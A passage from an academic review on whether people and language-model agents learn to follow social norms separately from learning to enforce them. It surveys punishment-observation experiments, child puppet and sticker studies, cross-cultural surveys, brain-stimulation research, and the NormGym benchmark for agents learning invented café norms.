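*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) does not use rewards. In their theory, a person acts by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. The person notices what is going on and recalls relevant memories, and a network trained on the surrounding culture fills in what someone like them would do in such a situation. People keep the rules they can state in memory. With enough repetition, norms become part of the network, and people follow them without thinking.

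In this account, a sanction influences bystanders as well as its target. When a person decides what to do, any sanction they have seen or heard about is part of the context and makes the sanctioned act a less likely continuation. Leibo and colleagues give the example of telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. This changes the friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave, even though it does not punish the prime minister.

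People also sanction because others do. Leibo and colleagues define behaviour as normative when a widespread convention of sanctioning supports it, so without enforcement there would be conventions but no norms. They conjecture that groups maintain their norms and newcomers adopt them by observing sanctions, but they do not test either claim.

On this theory, the same network produces both compliance and enforcement, but it completes the two situations differently. The newcomer may have seen dozens of people wait behind the mugs and nobody object when someone didn't. She would then wait her turn and say nothing to a queue-jumper, because that is what people like her seem to do. A manager with the same memories of the queue might speak up, having also seen managers correct people in other situations. A single mechanism can therefore produce every combination of complying and enforcing that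 two separate skills could.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory explains everything reward-based theories do with fewer assumptions, but its flexibility is also a weakness. Unless we know which precedents a person has absorbed, it is hard to predict from the theory whether practice at enforcing a norm should improve their compliance with it.

The theory is easier to test on an agent built from a language model, because researchers can edit its memory. Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to convention by imagining such an edit, which replaces memories of one action with memories of another. Researchers could give an agent memories of an office where people wait their turn and object to queue-jumpers, then change only the objections, so that colleagues say nothing. The theory implies that the agent should then object less often. It should also become somewhat more willing to jump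 the queue, since remembered sanctions discourage queue-jumping. If researchers instead kept the original memories and told the agent that it was a visitor, it might still wait its turn but leave the objecting to others.

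## Do people learn how to enforce separately from what to obey?

In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Élise Désilets and colleagues (2026) controlled which reactions to norm violations 314 adults saw. Participants then changed how they would punish violations themselves, but on average they did not change how wrong they thought the acts were. People can therefore learn something about how to enforce norms without learning anything new about what the norms forbid. The experiment did not measure compliance, and the closest comparison of enforcement and compliance comes from studies of children.

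### Watching how others react

The experiment used 39 short descriptions of people breaking everyday norms, such as swearing at their children's daycare. Each participant read 17 of them and rated each act from 1 (very appropriate) to 7 (very inappropriate). They also chose what they would do if they saw it. They could do nothing, talk negatively about the person to someone else (gossip), avoid the person in future (exclusion) or make a derogatory remark (confrontation).

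Participants then read the other 22 descriptions. For each one, they guessed how an earlier participant had reacted and then saw that person's real answer. The researchers had picked these answers so that each participant saw mostly one kind of punishment. In the gossip group, 15 of the 22 answers were gossip, four were other punishments and three were doing nothing. Finally, participants judged the original 17 acts again.

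| Participants saw mostly | Chose gossip (before → after) | Chose exclusion | Chose confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 2.55% → 5.97% | 0.54% → 0.67% | 0.74% → 0.83% |
| Exclusion | 3.37% → 4.38% | 1.24% → 2.66% | 1.30% → 1.38% |
| Confrontation | 2.62% → 3.58% | 0.56% → 0.83% | 1.00% → 1.64% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model and seem to describe a typical participant judging an act of average wrongness. The raw rates were higher, presumably because a few people punished a lot and some acts were much worse than others. At the start, participants chose gossip in 12 per cent of cases and did nothing in 73 per cent.

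Each punishment rose most in the group that had seen it most. The pattern is clearest for gossip, which rose significantly more in the gossip group than in either of the others. Exclusion and confrontation each rose significantly more in their own group than in one of the other two groups, but not both.

Participants saw reactions to one set of violations and then judged a different set, so they can't have been copying a response to a particular act. They seem to have learned something more general, such as that people in that setting gossip about offenders. This supports the view that a way of responding carries over from one norm to another. The berry world could not test that view because every violation there left the same mark.

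### Did participants think the acts were worse?

Participants probably did not gossip more solely because they had come to think worse of the acts. In the gossip group, the average rating became only 0.06 points harsher on the seven-point scale, and the data make a shift of more than about 0.16 unlikely. According to the researchers' model, rating an act one point worse multiplies the odds of gossiping, rather than doing nothing, by about 3.8. At that rate, ratings would have had to become about 0.7 points harsher to explain the whole increase in gossip.

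One result points the other way, with ratings rising by 0.23 points for acts where a participant switched from doing nothing to punishing. Désilets and colleagues see this as a sign that reacting and evaluating are linked, but leave open which drives which. The rise could also be a selection effect. People's ratings vary a little between occasions, and someone who happens to feel more strongly about an act the second time is more likely both to rate it worse and to punish it.

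The effects were small, and the choices were hypothetical. All 314 participants lived in Quebec, and 293 were women. The options were also crude, so somebody who would politely point out the row of mugs to a queue-jumper had to choose between a derogatory remark and something less direct. All three groups saw mostly punishment, so part of the general rise in punishing might have happened anyway on a second reading, though this would not explain the differences between the groups.

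Nobody in the experiment had to follow a norm, which is the main limitation for comparing enforcement with compliance. The experiment separates learning how to react from learning what the norms are, but participants may also have become more careful about their own behaviour after seeing so many people punished. Researchers could check this by giving participants a chance to break one of the norms afterwards.

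### Learning to want to punish

People can also pick up another person's desire to punish. *Learning moral values* (FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps, 2018) used a game in which participants received unfair splits of money from another player and decided how to respond. Participants who learned that someone else wanted to punish such splits became more punitive, while those who learned about a person with random preferences changed little. In later experiments with almost 400 people, described in Brown University's *Individuals are swayed by their peers, leading to more severe punishments* (2019), participants recommended 40 per cent more punishment after seeing the preferences of just a few others.

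A follow-up, *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, tested whether people would learn to punish unfairness even when it favoured them. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both players with nothing, so it is a costly way to punish the proposer.

In two experiments with 200 people each, participants made decisions on behalf of a "teacher" and were told after each one what the teacher would have preferred. Some teachers rejected only offers that gave them too little, while others also rejected offers that gave them too much. Participants then received offers of their own. In the first experiment, those whose teacher had rejected overly generous offers became more willing to turn down 90 cents out of a dollar. Their rejection rate for such offers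 rose by 15 percentage points more than the other group's, and their fairness ratings fell by about one point more on a seven-point scale.

In this study, punishment and judgements of fairness changed together. One likely reason is that the teachers often revealed their fairness ratings as well as their decisions, whereas participants in the Quebec experiment saw only reactions. If this explanation is right, what people learn from an enforcer depends on whether they hear a reason along with the punishment.

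The ultimatum game also makes enforcing hard to separate from complying, because a person who rejects 90 cents both punishes the proposer and refuses an unfair advantage. The journal eLife rated the evidence as incomplete, mainly because the difference could have arisen from the other group learning to feel less guilty about taking more than their share.

People can also punish more without learning anything new about the norm. In one experiment in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, participants judged people who had accidentally harmed someone. Those told to share the victim's pain punished more, but did not rate the act as more wrong.

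### Do groups differ in how they enforce?

Newcomers would have little to learn about enforcement beyond the norms themselves if every group punished the same way. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 22,863 people about acts such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral or depleting a shared resource. Participants rated how appropriate it would be to respond with an angry remark, gossip, avoidance or nothing.

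People rated doing nothing highest in 31 countries and making an angry remark highest in the other 26. The analysis adjusted for how inappropriate people in each country considered the violations, so the differences concern how to respond and not just how bad the acts seemed. In countries where people considered a sanction more appropriate, they also reported using it more.

A country's attitude to a particular sanction was fairly consistent across norms. A country's rating of gossip about someone who depletes a shared resource correlated at 0.92 with its overall rating of gossip. The correlation was 0.79 for an angry remark and 0.66 for avoidance. The overall ratings include the shared-resource example, which inflates these correlations somewhat. Approval of one sanction did not reliably go with approval of another. Countries that were more accepting of physical confrontation, for example,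 were less accepting of gossip (a correlation of −0.72).

Someone who moves abroad therefore can't work out the local metanorms just by learning which acts are forbidden. But once she has seen how people respond to a few violations, she can make a reasonable guess about the rest, much as participants did in the Quebec experiment. The survey can't show that people do learn metanorms this way, because it measured each country only once. Its participants were also students and others who were easy to recruit.

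### Children who correct a puppet

Children start enforcing rules at a young age. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught two- and three-year-olds a simple new game. After the child had played for a while, a puppet asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake. *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* reports that three-year-olds, and to some extent two-year-olds, protested against the mistakes in normative language.

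The puppet's mistake did the children no harm, so their protests were third-party enforcement, though only verbal. The review *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that such protests reveal more than obedience does. A child may follow a rule only to avoid trouble, but a child who corrects someone else for breaking it seems to care about the rule itself.

Children need very little teaching before they protest. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, adults showed children new actions without saying that this was how to do them, and the children still treated the actions as having a right and a wrong way. Similarly, Kenward (2012) found that preschoolers who had watched an adult include a needless step in a task objected when a puppet left it out.

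Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) conclude that children of two or three already understand the rules of a game as "agent-neutral", meaning that the rules apply to any player. If so, a child who learns how to play also learns what counts as a mistake by someone else, and can use the same knowledge to follow the rules and to enforce them.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the protest experiments provide limited evidence about how children come to understand norms, because the rules that define a game are not social norms. Someone who moves a chess piece wrongly is no longer playing chess, for example, while someone who jumps a queue for coffee is still getting coffee. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) also questions what the method can show about early normative understanding.

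The 2008 design also can't show whether a child could enforce a rule without having followed it. Every child played the game before the puppet arrived, so the children who protested had already practised following the rules.

Slightly older children can learn a method of punishment without accepting the demonstrator's choice of target. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, some children watched a demonstrator punish a doll that had not behaved antisocially. On their own turn, they usually punished the antisocial doll instead, despite a strong tendency to imitate. Like the adults in Quebec, these children seem to have treated how to punish and who deserves it as separate questions.

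### Endorsing a rule before following it

A child gives up almost nothing by telling a puppet that it has made a mistake, but giving away stickers is harder. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave four scented stickers to each of 102 children aged three to eight. Some could share them with a child who would visit later, and then said how many stickers a different child, who had supposedly taken part earlier, should have shared with them. Others said how many they themselves should share. In a second study, 59 more children predicted how many they would share.

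| Age | "I should give" | "Another child should give" | Actually gave | "I would give" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 2.40 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 2.35 | 1.15 | 1.37 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.71 | 2.09 |

Children of all ages thought that they and others should share stickers about equally, but only the oldest did so. The younger children knew that the rule applied to them. They don't seem to have given in to temptation at the last moment, since others their age correctly predicted that they would keep most of the stickers. Performance on two tests of self-control did not explain the gap between what children thought they should do and what they did, either. Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the rule by three and give it more weight as they get older.

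Only 11 of the three- and four-year-olds had a real chance to share, so the figures for that age are uncertain. The study also measured whether children endorsed a rule, not whether they enforced it, because no child had to do anything about someone who shared too little. Still, it suggests that a four-year-old who complains that her brother took too many sweets and then takes too many herself may understand the rule.

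These results also make it risky to compare ages across studies. Children say "no" to a puppet at three and share equally at seven or eight, but this gap doesn't show that enforcement comes first. Three-year-olds also comply with rules when it is easy, for example by playing a game the way an adult showed them. A fair comparison would have to make complying and enforcing equally hard.

### The same children, sharing and punishing

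House, Kanngiesser and colleagues come close to such a comparison in *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020). They tested 603 children aged 4 to 14 in Berlin, La Plata in Argentina, Phoenix in the United States, Pune in India, and two small rural societies, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Wichí of Argentina.

Each child first watched a video about sharing, then chose either to split two tokens equally with another child (the generous choice) or to keep both (the selfish choice). The child then watched a video about punishment, in which an adult said that it was good to take a token from somebody who had made the selfish choice, that it was good to take one from somebody who had made the generous choice, or that either was fine. Finally, the child received three tokens and could give one up to take a token away from another player. Sharing and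 punishing each meant giving up one token.

The sharing videos influenced children in all six societies by age seven or eight, and perhaps before age four in Berlin and Phoenix. The punishment videos influenced how often children punished selfish players only in La Plata, Phoenix and Pune, starting at about age six to eight. The punishment videos had no reliable effect at any age in Berlin or among the Shuar and Wichí.

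This is fairly good evidence of a dissociation between obeying and enforcing, because an adult's statement of a norm changed what the children did themselves but not how the same children punished others. The Shuar and Wichí groups had only 32 and 61 children, so the study could easily have missed an effect on punishment there. The Berlin result is more convincing because that group had 110 children.

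House and colleagues suggest that Berlin children may already have been certain that selfish players deserve punishment, which would have left the videos little to change. The children there did punish selfish players more than generous ones, even without being told to in a video. If so, they may have been just as able to learn about punishment as about sharing. Sharing and punishing also cost the same number of tokens, but that doesn't make them equally attractive, because sharing gives another child a token while punishing destroys two.

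Some children correctly reported that, according to the video, it was good to punish generous players, but they did not reliably do so themselves. This antisocial punishment may have contradicted too much of what they already believed. Children's existing views about a norm can affect whether they enforce it as taught, so learning how to enforce is not fully independent of learning what to obey.

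*How to Dax?* also measured enforcement and prosocial behaviour (kindness to others) in the same preschoolers. Prosocial behaviour was related to how much peers liked to play with a child, but enforcement was not. This hints that the two are distinct, although prosocial behaviour is not quite the same as following rules.

### Does early enforcement build on early compliance?

Heyes proposes that young children learn to comply first. They learn to give, for example, because giving earns them hugs and smiles, or because they see other children rewarded for it. They learn to reach for a toy through the same general learning processes, which many animals share. Children begin to think in terms of explicit rules and other people's expectations only later, mainly in middle childhood, and they learn to do so largely from what others say about right and wrong.

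She explains the puppet experiments without assuming that the children understand norms. Children expect the action they have just seen, and are used to getting approval for copying adults. A puppet that does something else surprises them unpleasantly and threatens that approval. The children have also learned that words like "no" and "must" tend to make others stop. On this view, a three-year-old protests to restore what is familiar.

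Familiarity, as Heyes uses the term, depends on the circumstances, so an act that is unremarkable outside a game can be surprising in the middle of one. The control condition in the 2008 experiment therefore doesn't refute an explanation based on familiarity, even though the puppet performed the same act in both conditions.

She suggests two better tests. Researchers could make the "wrong" action as familiar as the "right" one, or reward children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If she is right, protests should fade in the first case, and in the second, children should object when the puppet copies the adult. If children are applying a rule, neither change should matter much. When she wrote, she knew of no experiment that had done this.

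Familiarity alone does not easily explain the results with four-year-olds. The most familiar choice was to punish the doll that the adult had just punished, but the children usually chose the other one. However, four-year-olds have had years of experience with adults' reactions to bad behaviour, so general learning could still explain their choice.

Heyes also cites research on adults who have lived or played under institutions that effectively punish people for not giving. They give more in later games but are no more likely to punish others who don't, so their compliance again changes without a change in their enforcement. She argues that a new belief that giving is right would have changed both, so the institutions must have trained a habit. A simpler explanation is that people who are used to an institution that punishes may leave the punishing to it.

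Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, criticise the account but do not dispute the order. They ask which of its parts an animal needs before it counts as having norms. Female fruit flies copy one another's choice of mates, and it would be odd to call that a norm. Chimpanzees copy one another too, and one group took up a high-ranking female's habit of wearing grass in her ear, but there is little evidence that they enforce anything. Chimpanzees shown videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees killing an infant looked longer than they did at other aggression, but only one seemed upset. If this kind of copying counts as compliance, chimpanzees may have compliance with hardly any enforcement.

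Monsó and Moore's other objection is that Heyes has yet to explain how people came to say things like "your behaviour is inappropriate", which appeals to a standard that others share. "I do not like your behaviour", by contrast, expresses a preference. Researchers who believe that humans evolved a special psychology for norms, such as Michael Tomasello, already have an explanation. The distinction also matters for the puppet studies, because a toddler's "no" could express a preference or appeal to a shared standard.

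### One child and a whole group

Heyes proposes that children learn to comply before they learn to enforce. In the berry world the order was reversed, because no agent could learn to comply until others had learned to punish. A child, by contrast, is born among adults who already know how to praise, scold and set an example. Their enforcement can teach the child to comply, and the child can learn to enforce later. Enforcement would still come before compliance in the group as a whole, even though each child learns them in the opposite order.

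Heyes's explanation doesn't strictly require a child to comply first, either. Part of it is based on familiarity, and behaviour becomes familiar when a child sees it often, whether or not she does it herself. A girl who had only watched others line up their mugs might still dislike it when someone ignored the row. This part requires only that other people comply first. Only the part based on approval depends on the child's own behaviour, because she earns that approval by copying adults.

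Researchers could test this by teaching children a new game and letting half of them play it while the other half watched for the same amount of time. If players and watchers then corrected a rule-breaking puppet equally often, children would not need to follow a rule before they could enforce it. Some of the watchers could then play the game, half of them after correcting the puppet and half without having met it. If those who had corrected the puppet made fewer mistakes, enforcing the rule would have helped them follow it.

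The order in which a group learns to enforce and to obey rules is harder to study in people, because even young children already have some practice at both. The closest case to a group starting without practice may be one that invents its own rules. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, children do this spontaneously by the age of five when they play new games together. Researchers could film such games and record, for each new rule, whether a player first objects to a violation before or after most players have begun to follow the rule.

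## Are the people who follow norms the same people who enforce them?

Researchers can't tell from adults whether following norms or enforcing them came first, but they can check whether the two go together. If a single trait, such as caring about norms, explained both, people who never jump a queue would also be the most likely to object when someone else does. In experimental games, people who share fairly are somewhat more willing than others to punish a stranger who cheats another stranger. But when they lose out themselves, selfish people seem to punish about as often as cooperative ones.

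### Sharing fairly and punishing strangers

Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, asked 340 Americans to divide 10 points, worth 10 cents each, between themselves and a stranger who had no say. In this game, called the dictator game, the person dividing the points is the dictator. Each participant then watched another dictator and received 5 points to keep or spend. Half could spend them to punish the dictator, who lost three points for each point spent. The other half could spend them to compensate the recipient at the same rate.

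All participants also filled in personality questionnaires that measured politeness (respecting others and holding back aggressive or norm-breaking impulses), compassion (emotional concern for others) and honesty-humility (being fair-minded, sincere and not greedy). The table gives the correlations.

| | Points given as dictator | Points spent on punishing | Points spent on compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
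| Politeness | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Honesty-humility | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Compassion | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Points given as dictator | | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Polite people gave more, and compassion no longer predicted giving after controlling for politeness. Compassionate people did more for the victims of other dictators. Zhao and colleagues conclude that at least two separate mechanisms drive these behaviours. However, their evidence comes mostly from compensation, which is not enforcement in the sense used here because it helps the victim and does nothing to the violator. The link between compassion and punishment is so weak that it could be due to chance.

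The last row of the table suggests that complying and enforcing are related after all. People who gave more also punished more, and with 170 people in the punishment game, the true correlation is plausibly between about 0.18 and 0.45. Only 13 of the 88 people who punished anyone had given 30 per cent or less. Across the whole study, 28 per cent of participants kept everything. If the same share did so in the punishment game, that is about 48 people, of whom at most 13 punished anyone. This is roughly a quarter, compared with half of all players in the game.

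Part of this correlation probably has little to do with norms. Generous people also spent more on punishing dictators who had split the points equally (a correlation of 0.19), although those dictators had done nothing unfair. Some participants may have cared less about a few cents, which would make them look both fairer and more punitive.

Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether following norms and enforcing them go together. According to Zhao and colleagues, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found that people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and that punishment was also correlated across games, but that cooperation and punishment were unrelated. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* tested the same people in ten situations, including one where they could free-ride and one where they could punish, and reported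 that different aspects of cooperativeness were correlated.

### What a weak correlation can mean

Noise alone can make a correlation look weak. A single choice in a game is a poor measure of what somebody usually does, and the observed correlation shrinks accordingly:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability is how strongly two measurements of the same behaviour would correlate. If it were 0.5 for both giving and punishing, a true correlation of 0.64 between them would appear as 0.32, which is what Zhao and colleagues found.

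Noise is a poor explanation for Peysakhovich and colleagues' result, though. If their measures of punishment had been mostly noise, the punishment games would not have correlated with one another either. Cooperation also seems fairly stable. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, which covers more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, found that it is consistent across settings and over time.

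The remaining explanations are separate motives and separate learning, which are hard to distinguish using these games. The instructions explain what each choice does, and punishing only requires typing a number, so a participant who doesn't punish almost certainly knows how to. The games therefore mainly measure how much people want to comply or punish, not what they have learned.

### Free riders who punish

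Many theories predict that selfish people will leave punishment to others. Some economic models use a single number to represent a person's willingness to return both kindness and unkindness. Several evolutionary models leave out people who punish but don't cooperate. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018) tested the prediction on 456 students in Nottingham.

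The students played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each token contributed returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it. In the first phase, participants stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when others gave more, and the researchers called them conditional cooperators. About a quarter were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. This method separates selfish people from those who would cooperate but expect others not to.

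In the second phase, they played once with new partners. Without punishment, the free riders contributed 1.85 tokens on average and the conditional cooperators 7.39. When group members could punish one another, the free riders contributed almost as much as the cooperators, presumably to avoid punishment. The free riders also punished people who had contributed less than they had. The head counts below are those that fit the paper's percentages and test statistics.

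| What one unit spent on punishment took from the target | Free riders who punished a lower contributor | Conditional cooperators who did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units (first study) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| 3 units (second study) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 37 of 62 (60%) |
| 1 unit (second study) | 9 of 23 (39%) | 16 of 56 (29%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the first is based on only seven free riders. Together, though, the three comparisons make it unlikely that free riders punish much less often than cooperators.

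A desire not to fall behind could explain some of this. In a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, which Weber and colleagues discuss, a person's satisfaction when dealing with one other person is

own earnings − α × (amount behind the other) − β × (amount ahead of the other)

Somebody with a high α and a β of zero is willing to exploit others but hates being exploited. If one unit of punishment takes three from the target, the gap shrinks by two, so punishing is worthwhile when α is above 0.5. If it takes only one, both people lose the same amount, so the gap doesn't change and punishing is never worthwhile. Nine of the 23 free riders punished anyway, so they must have had another motive. Anger is a plausible one, because free riders got about as angry at low contributors as cooperators did, and angrier people spent more on punishment.

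This seems to contradict the dictator games, where people who kept everything seldom punished. The difference may be that a low contributor costs the punisher money, whereas an unfair dictator harms a stranger. Selfish people might get angry and often punish those who harm them (second-party punishment), but rarely punish those who harm others (third-party punishment). This is a guess, because no study here gave the same people the opportunity to do both.

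The free riders in the table were also an unusual group. Someone who contributes nothing can't meet anyone who contributed less, so the comparison includes only free riders who had contributed something, most likely under the threat of punishment. They were willing to enforce a norm they were following at the time, so the results don't show that people would punish others for something they were doing themselves.

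The two groups also differed in when they punished. In the first study, when the rest of the group had given a lot, cooperators were more likely to punish a low contributor and free riders were less likely. Weber and colleagues suggest that cooperators took high contributions as a sign of a norm worth enforcing. The free riders may have been less bothered because the others' generosity had left them better off. So the same amount of punishment can come from different motives.

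### Disapproving without punishing

People can agree that an act was wrong and still differ in whether they punish it. In *Choosy Moral Punishers*, Clavien, Tanner and colleagues (2012) visited school classes, posed as representatives of a music company, and asked 297 students to choose the winner of a violin competition, who would get a record deal. Some students heard that the better violinist used to mistune her classmates' instruments and mix up their scores just before concerts. Others heard only good things about her.

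Future teachers gave her 37 per cent fewer votes when they knew about her sabotage. Future police officers and high-school students hardly changed their votes, although about four in ten of them mentioned her misconduct in a questionnaire. Most of those said they had decided to disregard it. Voting was anonymous and free, so neither cost nor fear of retaliation can explain their restraint.

One explanation Clavien and colleagues favour is that people enforce norms mainly in situations that are familiar and relevant to their role. A future teacher, for example, may think it part of her job to deal with a pupil who sabotages others. But the students who voted for the better violinist may also have been following a norm, that judges in a music competition should judge the music. If so, they cared about norms but held metanorms under which this was the wrong occasion for a sanction. The experiment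 can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't measure whether the students behaved well themselves.

People can also punish behaviour that is common in a group. In *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* (Bone, Silva and Raihani, 2014), 210 people observed groups of four in which either one or three players had defected. Each defector had taken 30 cents for themselves instead of earning 20 cents for every member of the group. An observer could pay 5 cents to fine any number of players 15 cents each. Observers punished 36 per cent of defectors in both cases, and almost never punished cooperators, even when only one player in the group had cooperated.

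Here the observer paid a single fixed fee, but in most earlier experiments punishing three defectors cost three times as much as punishing one. Bone and colleagues argue that this may be why common violations attracted less punishment in those experiments.

The result also counts against the idea that adults punish whatever behavior is unusual in the group they are watching, as Heyes suggests small children may do, because observers did not punish a lone cooperator among defectors. But the observers had known about selfishness long before the game, and may have judged defecting wrong by everyday standards. Bone and colleagues acknowledge that this would make what is common within one short game nearly irrelevant.

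### One brain region, two kinds of behaviour

*The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* (Zoh, Chang and Crockett, 2021) reviews evidence that complying with norms and enforcing them use overlapping parts of the brain. Entirely different parts would suggest that the two are separate abilities. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the side of the front of the brain, is active when people share fairly, answer honestly or return a favour, and also when they punish someone for treating them or a third person unfairly.

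This overlap is weak evidence that a single ability underlies both complying and enforcing, because the area has many other functions. According to Zoh and colleagues, neurons there track which rule a monkey is applying in a nonsocial task, and the same kind of mechanism seems to help people stick to a diet. Complying and enforcing may have in common only that both require a person to weigh several considerations before acting.

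A brain scan is also too coarse to show whether regulating one's own behaviour and judging others' use the same neurons. In single-cell recordings from another part of the monkey prefrontal cortex, one set of neurons encoded the monkey's own rewards and a different set, mixed in among them, encoded another monkey's. A scan would show these as one active area. The neurons for regulating oneself and judging others could be mixed together in the same way, though nobody has yet looked at norm-following or enforcement in individual monkey neurons.

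### What stimulation changed and left alone

Brain scans record activity while people decide. To test whether a brain area affects the decision, researchers alter the area's activity by applying a weak electric current or a magnetic field through the skull.

In *Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation*, Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013) used an electric current to raise or lower activity in the right lateral prefrontal cortex, which includes the dorsolateral area. The 63 participants decided how much money to share with an anonymous partner, sometimes knowing the partner could punish them. They shared 10 to 25 per cent on average when punishment was impossible and 40 to 50 per cent when it was possible, according to Scientific American's *Brain Stimulation Can Control Compliance with Social Norms*.

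Raising activity increased sharing under threat of punishment by 33.5 per cent but reduced voluntary sharing, while lowering it cut sharing under threat by 22.7 per cent and increased voluntary sharing. Ruff told Scientific American that the stimulation makes people respond more to the threat of punishment, rather than making them "better people". Participants' beliefs about what was fair and how much punishment to expect stayed the same.

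In terms of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formula, the stimulation changed C, how strongly a person wants to avoid breaking a norm, but not P, the belief that the norm is in force. It must have moved two parts of C, the fear of punishment and the person's own reluctance to be unfair, in opposite directions. There may therefore be more than one kind of compliance, and a study that measures only voluntary sharing, as the dictator games do, could miss a link between enforcement and compliance under threat of punishment.

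These results need some caution. Fields (2013) reports in *Neural Circuits of Fair Play Discovered in the Human Brain* that all the participants were young women. Gross, Emmerling and colleagues (2018) object in *Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* that such studies can't distinguish following a norm from being kind, because the fair choice is also the generous one. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Right Lateral Prefrontal Cortex* reports that stimulating the same region did change people's beliefs about the norm in a voluntary contributions game.

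Buckholtz, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *From Blame to Punishment*, disrupted the dorsolateral area with magnetic pulses while volunteers read about crimes ranging from theft to murder. In separate sessions, the volunteers rated how blameworthy the offender was and chose a punishment. The pulses lowered the punishments they chose for responsible offenders but did not change their ratings of blame (Harvard Gazette, *Pinpointing punishment*, 2015).

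The pulses seem to have altered how people combined the offender's culpability with the harm done. Suppose an attacker who meant to do serious damage only breaks somebody's arm, so that culpability is 8 out of 10 and harm is 4. Someone who gives culpability 60 per cent of the weight and harm 40 per cent would choose a punishment of 6.4. With those weights reversed, the punishment would be 5.6. These numbers are made up, but the real effect was also mostly on crimes like this, where the harm was fairly mild and the intention worse. Buckholtz called the effect "quite modest", and the volunteers paid nothing to punish the criminals, who were imaginary.

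| Intervention | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Raising right lateral prefrontal activity (Ruff and colleagues) | More sharing under threat, less voluntary sharing | Beliefs about fairness and expected punishment |
| Lowering it (Ruff and colleagues) | Less sharing under threat, more voluntary sharing | The same beliefs |
| Disrupting the right dorsolateral area (studies reviewed by Zoh and colleagues) | Less fair sharing in repeated games; less costly punishment by victims | Views of what is fair |
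| Disrupting the dorsolateral area (Buckholtz and colleagues) | Less punishment of responsible offenders | Ratings of blame |

Most of these interventions separate knowing what is right from acting on it. That fits Sripada and Stich's single store of norms, but it provides much less evidence about whether the motives to comply and to punish are separate. Showing that they are would require an intervention that changes compliance but not enforcement in the same people, or the reverse, and none of these experiments measured both. *Neural components of altruistic punishment* presents results on rejecting unfair offers alongside Ruff and colleagues' results on sharing, but the two sets of results come from different experiments.

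The stimulation also acted on adults who had learned about fairness and punishment years before. It shows which brain areas they use to make decisions, and people can use one area for two things they learned separately. A closer test of learning would teach people an unfamiliar norm during stimulation and then, after the stimulation wore off, measure how well they follow the norm and how well they enforce it.

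Results from adults may not explain children's behaviour either. The right lateral prefrontal cortex matures late, and Ruff suggested to Fields that this may be one reason why teenagers struggle to control themselves even when they know the risks. But late maturation may not explain why the four-year-olds said they should share their stickers and then kept them. Nobody threatened those children with punishment, and in the adults, lowering activity in this region made voluntary sharing more common. If an immature region behaved like a suppressed one, young children should have given away more stickers than older ones, but they gave away fewer.

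## Can language-model agents learn an unstated norm, and does judging others help?

Language-model agents have already learned many human norms from their training text, so an agent that waits its turn may only be repeating what it has read. To test whether an agent can learn a norm from the agents around it, researchers have to invent norms that nobody has written about.

Li and colleagues used NormGym to test whether agents can learn an unstated norm. Networks trained from scratch often just waited. Language models did much better, but the best one still failed almost half of its tests. The researchers also trained a small model to comply, to judge other agents' acts, or to do both. Practice at judging may help an agent comply, but the evidence for this is only a handful of successes.

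### A café with an invented rule

NormGym has 50 arbitrary norms in four families.

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access (where agents may go) | 12 | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure (how or when they may act) | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row |
| Coordination (how they line up) | 16 | The queue takes one step left from the counter, then runs straight back |
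| Allocation (who gets what) | 11 | At most two agents may be in the marked zone |

The language model controls a newcomer in a café with five to nine other agents. The café is drawn as a grid seen from above. The newcomer has a task in two parts, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At each step, the newcomer moves one cell or waits. A simple planning program controls each of the other agents, and all but one of these programs take the norm into account. When any agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears beside it for one step. The newcomer gets 10 points for each part of its task and loses 20 for a violation, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task.

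After each decision, the model writes its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. This phase lasts 200 steps. The researchers then hold the last guess fixed and test the agent six times, three in the café and three in a layout it has not seen, such as a bank or a library. They arrange the starting points and goals so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

An agent could avoid every violation by standing still, so the main measure is joint success, the share of tests in which the agent finishes both parts of its task and never breaks the norm.

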